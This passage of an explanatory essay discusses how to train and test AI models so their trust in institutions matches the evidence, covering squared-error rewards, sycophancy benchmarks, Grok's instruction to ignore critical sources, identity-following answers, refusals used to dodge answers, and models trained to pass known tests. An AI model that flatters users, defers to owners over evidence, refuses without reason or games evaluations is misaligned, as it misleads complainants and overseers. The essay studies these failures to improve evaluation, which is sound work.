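The simplest such rule is squared error. If the model states a probability q and the charge proves true, the cost is (1 − q)². If it proves false, the cost is q². Suppose that charges of a certain kind, such as wrongly calculated benefit debts, prove true 60% of the time. A model that takes the claimant's side and states 0.9 pays, on average,

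0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33

A model that states 0.6 pays

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

More generally, if the true frequency is p, the average cost works out as

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part does not depend on what the model says. The first is zero only when q equals p, so both flattering the claimant and defending the office cost something. Plain distance from the truth looks like an equally natural penalty, but it rewards exaggeration:

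| Stated probability | Average squared error | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Under the distance penalty, the model does best by declaring itself certain that every claimant is right.

Squared error also rewards a model for judging each charge on its evidence, as calibrated trust requires. Suppose half of these charges come with payslips and prove true 90% of the time, while the other half come without and prove true 30% of the time. A model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to every charge has an expected squared error of 0.24. A model that assigns 0.9 to the charges with payslips and 0.3 to those without has expected errors of 0.09 and 0.21, or 0.15 on average.

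Damani and colleagues tested this kind of reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They added a squared-error term to the usual reward for correct answers on factual and mathematical questions. The models' stated confidence became much more accurate, and they answered about as many questions correctly as before. Ordinary rewards for correctness tended to make models overconfident because they rewarded a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. Accusations against institutions are harder to train on because, unlike maths problems, they have no answer key.

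### Who decides which grievances were right?

Someone has to supply the outcomes that a scoring rule uses. If a developer had treated official decisions as the correct answers in 2018, Robodebt's debts would have counted as valid and the people disputing them as mistaken. The reward would then have taught the model to side with the government. Using Dutch court rulings would have had the same effect until October 2019.

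Waiting for independent findings helps, but the complaints that get investigated are unusual. Suppose 1,000 people complain about an agency, and an ombudsman investigates the 100 most promising cases and upholds 75. If 20% of the other 900 complaints are also justified, the total is 255, or about 26%. A model trained only on the investigated cases would learn to estimate 75%. Developers could reduce this error by having investigators examine a random sample of ordinary complaints, which would be expensive, or by telling the model how each case came to be investigated. They should also label complaints that nobody examined as unresolved, because treating them as false rewards institutions that refuse to investigate. Charges about motives, such as "they lied", may never be resolved, in which case a scoring rule can't be applied.

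### Outdated examples and hidden signals

Training examples reflect how much trust an institution deserved when they were written. Replies from early 2025 that cite the CDC's website on autism, for example, were sound at the time but needed replacing by that December. Even after a developer replaces such examples, the model already in use keeps the habit they taught until the next round of training. OpenAI says its training may also lag behind changes to the Model Spec. It would be safer to train the model to check, using examples in which it opens the agency's current page, compares it with the research and sometimes finds the page unreliable.

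Removing bad examples may not remove sycophancy either. Blank and colleagues searched the roughly 260,000 pairs in OLMo 3's preference data for conversations in which a user corrected the assistant on a fact. They found 11, and the assistant didn't wrongly give in during any of them. They then deleted up to 60,000 suspect pairs, which they found with a method that had worked on other unwanted behaviours, but this had little effect. The sycophancy came from a faint difference between the two models' writing, spread across the whole set. Swapping the labels, so that the tiny model's replies became the preferred ones, cut the rate to 0.6%.

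A developer could presumably pass on a bias towards or against government agencies in the same way, even if no training example mentioned one, though Blank and colleagues tested only sycophancy. Across their 15 training runs, the ratio between the rates at which the two example-writing models caved in predicted most of the variation in the finished model's rate. Developers could therefore take the easy precaution of testing the models that write the examples, which may tell them more than reading the examples would.

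### Pressure from governments and owners

The people who own or pay for an assistant may not want its trust to be calibrated. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who owns Grok's developer, xAI, spread misinformation. A senior engineer said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. That July, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI then added an instruction that Grok's answers should come from independent analysis, not the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

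OpenAI has promised never to intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but the promise doesn't cover what other organisations build with its models. The Model Spec lets those organisations explicitly steer a model's point of view within safety limits, so a benefits office could apparently have its chatbot present the office's side of a disputed debt. A claimant who took that chatbot for a neutral adviser would be badly misled. Publishing the chatbot's instructions would help, as would telling claimants that it represents the office.

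Pressure on training is harder to detect than pressure on prompts. Users discovered Grok's February instruction because they could get the assistant to recite it. If a company gave in to a minister by training its assistant on example replies that were slightly kinder to the ministry, users would have no instruction to find.

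## Measuring whether an assistant's trust is calibrated

If a company secretly trained its assistant to go easy on a ministry, outsiders could find out by testing the assistant's answers. They would need both true and false complaints about the ministry, since defending it is a fault only when the complaint is true. Current tests measure related habits, including political slant, flattery and coldness, but none of those described below checks whether an assistant sides with complainants who are right and disagrees with those who are wrong.

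### Political slant in answers to angry questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question: one neutral, two mildly slanted (liberal and conservative) and two emotionally charged. A charged question about immigration, for example, says that the country is being invaded and asks why the government doesn't use the military. A language model grades each reply for five kinds of bias on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

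| Kind of bias | What it means | How it might appear in a reply to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts | "Your so-called 'concerns' about the CDC are a common talking point" |
| User escalation | Mirroring and amplifying the user's political stance | "They have been betraying families for years" |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own | "I think this administration is a disgrace" |
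| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one side where several legitimate views exist | Giving only the case for school vaccine requirements |
| Political refusal | Declining to answer without a good reason | "I can't discuss government agencies" |

OpenAI found little bias on neutral or mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones, especially liberal ones. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Few conversations are about politics, so this figure doesn't measure how often an angry citizen gets a biased reply.

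User escalation is close to the fault of the reply that agrees with the parent, and user invalidation is close to the fault of the defending reply. But none of the five scores measures factual accuracy. A reply that calmly told the parent that experts are divided over vaccines and autism could do well on all of them. A correct reply could lose marks for asymmetric coverage if the grader treated both sides of the autism question as legitimate. OpenAI also ran the test without web search, which an assistant needs to find out what the CDC's page now says.

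### Flattery and coldness over a longer conversation

*FIGS* illustrates its rules with an example closer to a real grievance. A team lead is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline, suspects it was on purpose and wants help drafting a complaint. A good reply acknowledges the frustration but doesn't treat the missed deadline as proof of intent.

The test has 500 invented scenarios, of which 390 target sycophancy and 110 target acknowledgement. One language model plays the user in a ten-turn conversation (five messages and five replies) and adapts its pressure to the assistant's replies. Another scores the whole conversation separately for sycophancy and acknowledgement, from 1 (a pass) to 4.

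With ordinary instructions, the eight models failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy scenarios. About 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them. Seven of the models failed at most 5.5% of the acknowledgement scenarios, but Grok, the least sycophantic model, failed 26.4%.

The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell sharply in all eight, but failures of acknowledgement rose in all eight, and the rise was statistically significant in five. For four models, the researchers also tried a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. These are the failure rates for two of them:

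| | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt | Prompt aimed at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, acknowledgement | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, acknowledgement | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |

The prompt aimed at both is probably the best choice for someone with a grievance, although it leaves more sycophancy than the accuracy prompt. But the researchers adjusted it by hand to score well under their own rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

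The failure rates also overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and, when only one made a trial model fail, kept that one. All the conversations are in English, one model plays every user, and one model does all the marking. On conversations held back for checking, its marks matched those of human raters about as well as the raters' marks matched one another.

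For grievances, the main weakness of the sycophancy score is that it is based on claims that favour the user beyond the evidence. An assistant that habitually defended institutions would seldom make such claims, so it could get a good score while wrongly doubting people whose complaints were justified.

### Answers that follow the user's identity

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested whether six AI systems change their position to suit the user. Scripted users revealed their views in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a straight answer. The main experiment covered subjects such as abortion and climate change, and a supplement covered vaccine safety. In the supplement, users expressed one of five views, from strongly sceptical of vaccines to strongly accepting of the evidence, or revealed no view. GPT-5.5 scored 5,400 answers on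 a scale from 0 (against vaccines) to 10 (vaccines are safe and effective).

| System | Average change in score for each step towards accepting the evidence | Average first answer to users who revealed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.00 | 8.44 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.05 | 9.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.06 | 9.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.24 | 10.00 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.61 | 10.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.70 | 6.98 |

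Grok's answers averaged 5.21 for strongly sceptical users and 3.71 for moderately sceptical ones, so a parent with moderate doubts would have received the worst information. Gemma declined to take a position in 47% of its answers to strongly sceptical users, who had the most to gain from a clear answer. If Timoneda had counted each refusal as a neutral 5, Gemma's figure would have risen from 0.61 to 0.87, so an audit should report refusals separately.

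These results come from a single judge, which was also one of the systems under test. A change of zero is not enough to show calibrated trust, because an assistant that told everyone vaccines were dangerous would also score zero. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that ten models shifted their political positions with the user's wording, premises and stated ideology. It recommends measuring both a model's position and how far it moves.

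A model can also give way by degrees, for example by going from "there is no good evidence for that" to "that is possible". Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured such shifts in 18 models, using 349 claims and about 11,000 prompts. For each prompt, two language models estimated how probable the user seemed to think the claim was (v). They then estimated how probable the reply made it sound (c). The researchers fitted a line for each claim:

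ln(c / (1 − c)) = α + β × ln(v / (1 − v))

The Pander Score is 100 times the average β. If a user goes from undecided to 90% sure, the user's odds rise from 1 to 9. A model with a score of 28 then multiplies the odds its reply conveys by 9^0.28, or about 1.85, so a reply that would have conveyed a 50% probability would convey 65% instead. With a score of 70, the reply would convey 82%.

| Model | Score when the user asks about a claim | Score when the user sets a task that assumes it |
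|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

Every model deferred to the user more when the user set it a task. The test counted only tasks in which the truth clearly mattered, so that an innocent request for debating points would not raise the score. Complaint letters could carry the same risk, since an assistant might question a parent who asks "Is the clinic hiding my son's report?" but go along with "Write to the clinic about how they hid my son's report."

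Botas and colleagues removed prompts in which the user supplied new evidence, because a model ought to respond to evidence. Grievances usually contain some, such as the dates of unreturned calls, so the score doesn't measure whether an assistant gives a complainant's testimony the right weight. The scores also depend on the judge. When each of the two judges was used alone, one scored every model 6 to 34 points higher on tasks than the other did, although the ranking hardly changed.

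### When resisting users becomes stubbornness

An assistant that never changed its position would get a perfect Pander Score, but it would also ignore an ombudsman's finding if a user pasted one into the conversation.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) suggests that this is a practical danger. The researchers asked models factual questions and added a claim that contradicted the model's first answer. The first answer was right in half the cases, and the claim was right in the other half. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so it looks far less sycophantic. But when the claim came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

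Some of Opus's resistance was useful, since half the claims were false. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers tried to make individual models less sycophantic. Prompts that warned only about users also made models less willing to accept what reliable sources said, and the two effects were strongly correlated (0.87 for the four leading models).

The researchers then took two small open models and set 1,000 of each model's billions of weights to zero, choosing the ones that contributed most to examples of sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general ability, but they also accepted fewer accurate corrections from reliable sources. Sycophancy and justified changes of mind therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights, at least in those models.

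The *FIGS* results look more reassuring. Even with the accuracy prompt, the judge never recorded a model failing to revise its view when the user gave good evidence. Users in those scenarios gave detailed evidence, such as a colleague's written admission, whereas Shapira and colleagues mostly supplied a bare claim and a description of its source. But the judge was also told that this failure was rare and that it shouldn't guess that it had occurred, so it may have missed some cases.

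A test can make the opposite mistake and treat every change of mind as weakness. *FIGS* applied the scoring method of an earlier benchmark, SYCON Bench, to 55 conversations in which users supplied valid new evidence. The method recorded a reversal in 25 of them, but the judge used in *FIGS* found nothing wrong with 14 of those.

How often a model reverses its answer also depends on how the user objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 11 models for moral verdicts and then had the user either state the opposite opinion or dispute the answer without giving one. GPT-5-mini reversed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opinion than after no objection, and 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 points for the opinion and 21.7 for the challenge. Across the models, the ranking under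 one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to the ranking under the other. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks each fix the content of the objection, the number of turns and whether the user names an answer. A grievance test should vary all three, because some people write "they lied to me" and others write "are you sure they didn't?"

### The missing test

A better test would use past grievances, half of which an independent body later upheld and half of which the evidence later refuted. For each one, the researchers would give the assistant the complaint, the institution's answer and the documents available at the time, but not the outcome. They would ask the assistant to respond to the complainant, then record whether it endorsed the charge.

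The true and false complaints should match in everything except the evidence. If the true ones were calm and detailed and the false ones were furious and vague, an assistant could pass the test by judging how people write. Suppose two shopkeepers each blame a government payment system for missing money. They are equally angry, and the agency gives both the same answer. One file shows that two other shops have reported the same fault, while the other shows that money goes missing only on days when a particular employee is working. An assistant should be able to use this evidence to judge the cases differently. If the evidence were the same in both files, it could only tell them apart by luck.

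Researchers could then rewrite each complaint to change the user's anger or politics, or to ask for a letter instead of an opinion. They should include some files that don't settle the matter, where the right answer is that nobody can tell yet. They should also give acknowledgement and practical help their own scores.

### Discernment and response bias

Imagine that two assistants take this test with 50 true charges and 50 false ones. Assistant A endorses 45 of the true charges and 30 of the false. Assistant B endorses 20 of the true charges and 5 of the false. Let H be the share of true charges that an assistant endorses and F the share of false charges. The simplest measure of discernment is

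discernment = H − F

The discernment score is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 for A and 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 for B. Both assistants also judge 65 of the 100 charges correctly. But A makes 30 of its 35 errors by endorsing false charges, and B makes 30 of its 35 by failing to support true ones. A company that published only the discernment score or only the accuracy would make the two assistants look identical.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, measures this difference. It assumes that each charge produces some amount of apparent evidence and that the assistant endorses the charge when this amount passes a threshold. One number, d-prime, measures how far apart true and false charges seem to the assistant. Another, the criterion c, measures how high it sets the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the standard formulas to study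 when language models decide to act:

d-prime = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 90% becomes 1.28. Shares below 50% become negative numbers.

| | True charges endorsed | False charges endorsed | Discernment | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 0.30 | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 | −0.77 |
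| Assistant B | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.30 | −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03 | +0.77 |

An assistant favors the accusation when c is negative and the institution when c is positive. If either assistant kept its d-prime but had a c of zero, it would endorse about 35 of the true charges and 15 of the false ones. Its discernment would rise to about 0.40, even though it would be no better at reading the evidence. This is a reason to report d-prime as well as the simpler difference, which falls when an assistant strongly favors either side.

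The lean also affects what users can learn from a reply. In this test, 60% of the charges A endorses are true (45 of 75), compared with 80% for B (20 of 25). But A is more informative when it declines to endorse a charge, since only 20% of those charges are true, compared with 40% for B.

Which assistant is more accurate overall depends on the share of complaints that are justified. At the same rates, if 250 of 1,000 complaints to an agency were justified, A would judge 525 correctly and B would judge 775. If 750 were justified, A would judge 775 correctly and B would judge 525. H and F don't depend on this share, provided that the complaints are otherwise similar.

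Because of inductive risk, the best lean depends on how harmful a mistake would be, so it may differ between a disputed debt and a claim that the CDC is hiding vaccine injuries. Developers should also calculate c separately for different institutions and users. An assistant that leaned towards accusing health agencies (−0.77) and towards siding with tax offices (+0.77) would look neutral on average.

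Small samples make estimates of discernment imprecise. With 50 charges of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for a discernment of 0.30 runs from about 0.14 to 0.46, compared with 0.25 to 0.35 for 500 of each. The formula for d-prime gives no finite value if an assistant endorses none of the false charges, because z of zero is minus infinity. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of endorsements and 1 to the number of charges.

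The formula also assumes that the apparent evidence varies as much among true charges as among false ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports that this assumption failed for every model it examined. Researchers can address this problem by asking the assistant how probable each charge is and calculating H and F at several thresholds. They can also score these probabilities with a proper scoring rule, but that should not replace d-prime and c. The paper also shows that models with different combinations of sensitivity and bias can look alike on ordinary measures of calibration.

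### Does reliance rise with an agency's record?

Endorsing or rejecting a charge is only an indirect sign of how much an assistant trusts an institution. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured reliance on a source more directly. Models read a workplace conversation in which four sources, one of them an outside institution, gave conflicting figures, and then produced their own estimate. One of the scenarios was about how common a disease is. The measure is

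reliance = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (chosen source's figure − average of the other sources)

Suppose an agency says that 10% of people have a disease, the other sources average 5%, and the model settles on 8%. The model has moved three-fifths of the way from 5% to 10%, so its reliance on the agency is 0.6. Researchers can't tell from that number alone whether the agency deserved so much weight. To find out, they could vary the agency's past accuracy and check whether reliance rises and falls with it. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy increased.

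In real conversations, nobody tells the assistant how often a source is accurate, so it has to estimate this itself. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an existing benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates misjudging a source's reliability from failing to use a correct judgement. The same distinction would help with public agencies, because an assistant that still thinks the CDC's autism page is reliable needs better information, while one that knows the page is unreliable but repeats it anyway needs different training.

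### Memory, hindsight and the choice of cases

The best-documented cases are poor test questions. A model that has read about Robodebt or Horizon can side with the complainants from memory, even if it would have sided with the institution given only the evidence available at the time. Researchers can test for this by removing the evidence from the case files. If the model still gives the right answer much more often than chance, it probably recognises the cases. Little-known decisions and those published after the model's training ended are safer choices, although an assistant with web search might still find them.

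Another solution is to invent an institution and supply its record, much as *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* gives fictional informants a record of past accuracy. This prevents the assistant from relying on recall, but it leaves out the assistant's own beliefs about the CDC or the tax office, which the test should also measure. A good test would use both real and invented institutions and report the results separately.

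An assistant that endorsed a charge on strong evidence may have reasoned well even if an unexpected document later cleared the agency. Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a change of mind by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer proved correct. A panel could read the same files as the assistant, without knowing the outcomes, and estimate how probable each charge was. But the panel might share the deference that misled courts in the Post Office and Dutch cases, so researchers should also consider the eventual outcomes.

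The choice of cases can tilt the result, because famous scandals favour a suspicious assistant and dismissed complaints favour a deferential one. Complaints that an ombudsman found to be false should be grouped separately from those not upheld for lack of evidence. Timoneda registered the topics, scripts and scoring method before collecting the main data. Researchers could also register their rules for choosing grievances, and ask both critics and defenders of public bodies to review them.

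### Biased judges and models trained to pass

Language models usually grade these tests, and their own biases affect the scores. *FIGS* reran an earlier sycophancy test on 400 exchanges. The test counted 93 of them as sycophantic when GPT-4o graded the answers and 40 when Gemini 3.8 Flash did.

Judges can also disagree about how to score a one-word answer. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, the user later asked whether people should have free access to guns, and Grok sometimes answered just "Yes". GPT-5.5 scored that answer as 0, the most permissive position on gun control, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave it a neutral 5. Grok's answers about guns clearly followed the user's views on abortion when GPT-5.5 scored them, but the effect was about a quarter as large and not statistically significant when Claude did.

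The proposed test would make the judge's task easier, because it would only have to decide whether the reply endorsed the charge, not whether the institution was guilty. Even so, a judge that trusts health agencies might read "they should have called you" as an endorsement when the user accuses the CDC but as sympathy when the user accuses a water company. Researchers can check for this by changing the institution's name in the same reply. They should also use judges from several developers and have people mark a sample of the replies.

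Once a test becomes well known, companies may train their models to pass it. *FIGS* warns against using its judge as a training reward, because a model would learn to satisfy that judge's reading of the rules. Researchers running a grievance test should keep many of the cases secret and replace them regularly.

Evaluators should also watch for assistants that pass by refusing to commit to an answer. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) describes a test in which models could answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". The researchers tracked movement between all three answers to see whether a remedy reduced wrong agreement or merely increased uncertainty. In a grievance test, an assistant that replaced every false endorsement with "I can't tell" would have improved only if it still supported the charges that the evidence established.

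### What users believe afterwards

A judge can classify a reply correctly and still miss its effect on the user. People often take neutral replies as agreement, so an assistant that never endorsed a false charge could still leave users more convinced of it. An accurate but cold reply might have the same effect if the user stopped reading.

Researchers could test this by recruiting people who are about to complain to a public body and randomly assigning them to different assistants. Before the first conversation and again several months later, they would ask each person how likely the accusation was to be true and how far they trusted the institution, both on the disputed matter and on unrelated ones. Once the complaints had been decided, the researchers could calculate the users' own discernment. A good assistant would make people with justified complaints more confident in their accusations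 than people with mistaken ones. It would not make users less willing to believe sound advice on unrelated matters, such as advice on measles when the complaint was about a phone call.

The study should also record whether people complained, met their deadlines and got a remedy. It would be unethical to assign anyone to an assistant that the researchers expected to mislead them, so the researchers would have to compare two versions that both seemed acceptable. Decisions could take a year or more, and by then the company might have replaced the model. For the results to guide the design of later assistants, the researchers should vary particular features of the replies, such as whether the assistant states its disagreement before or after acknowledging the person's anger.
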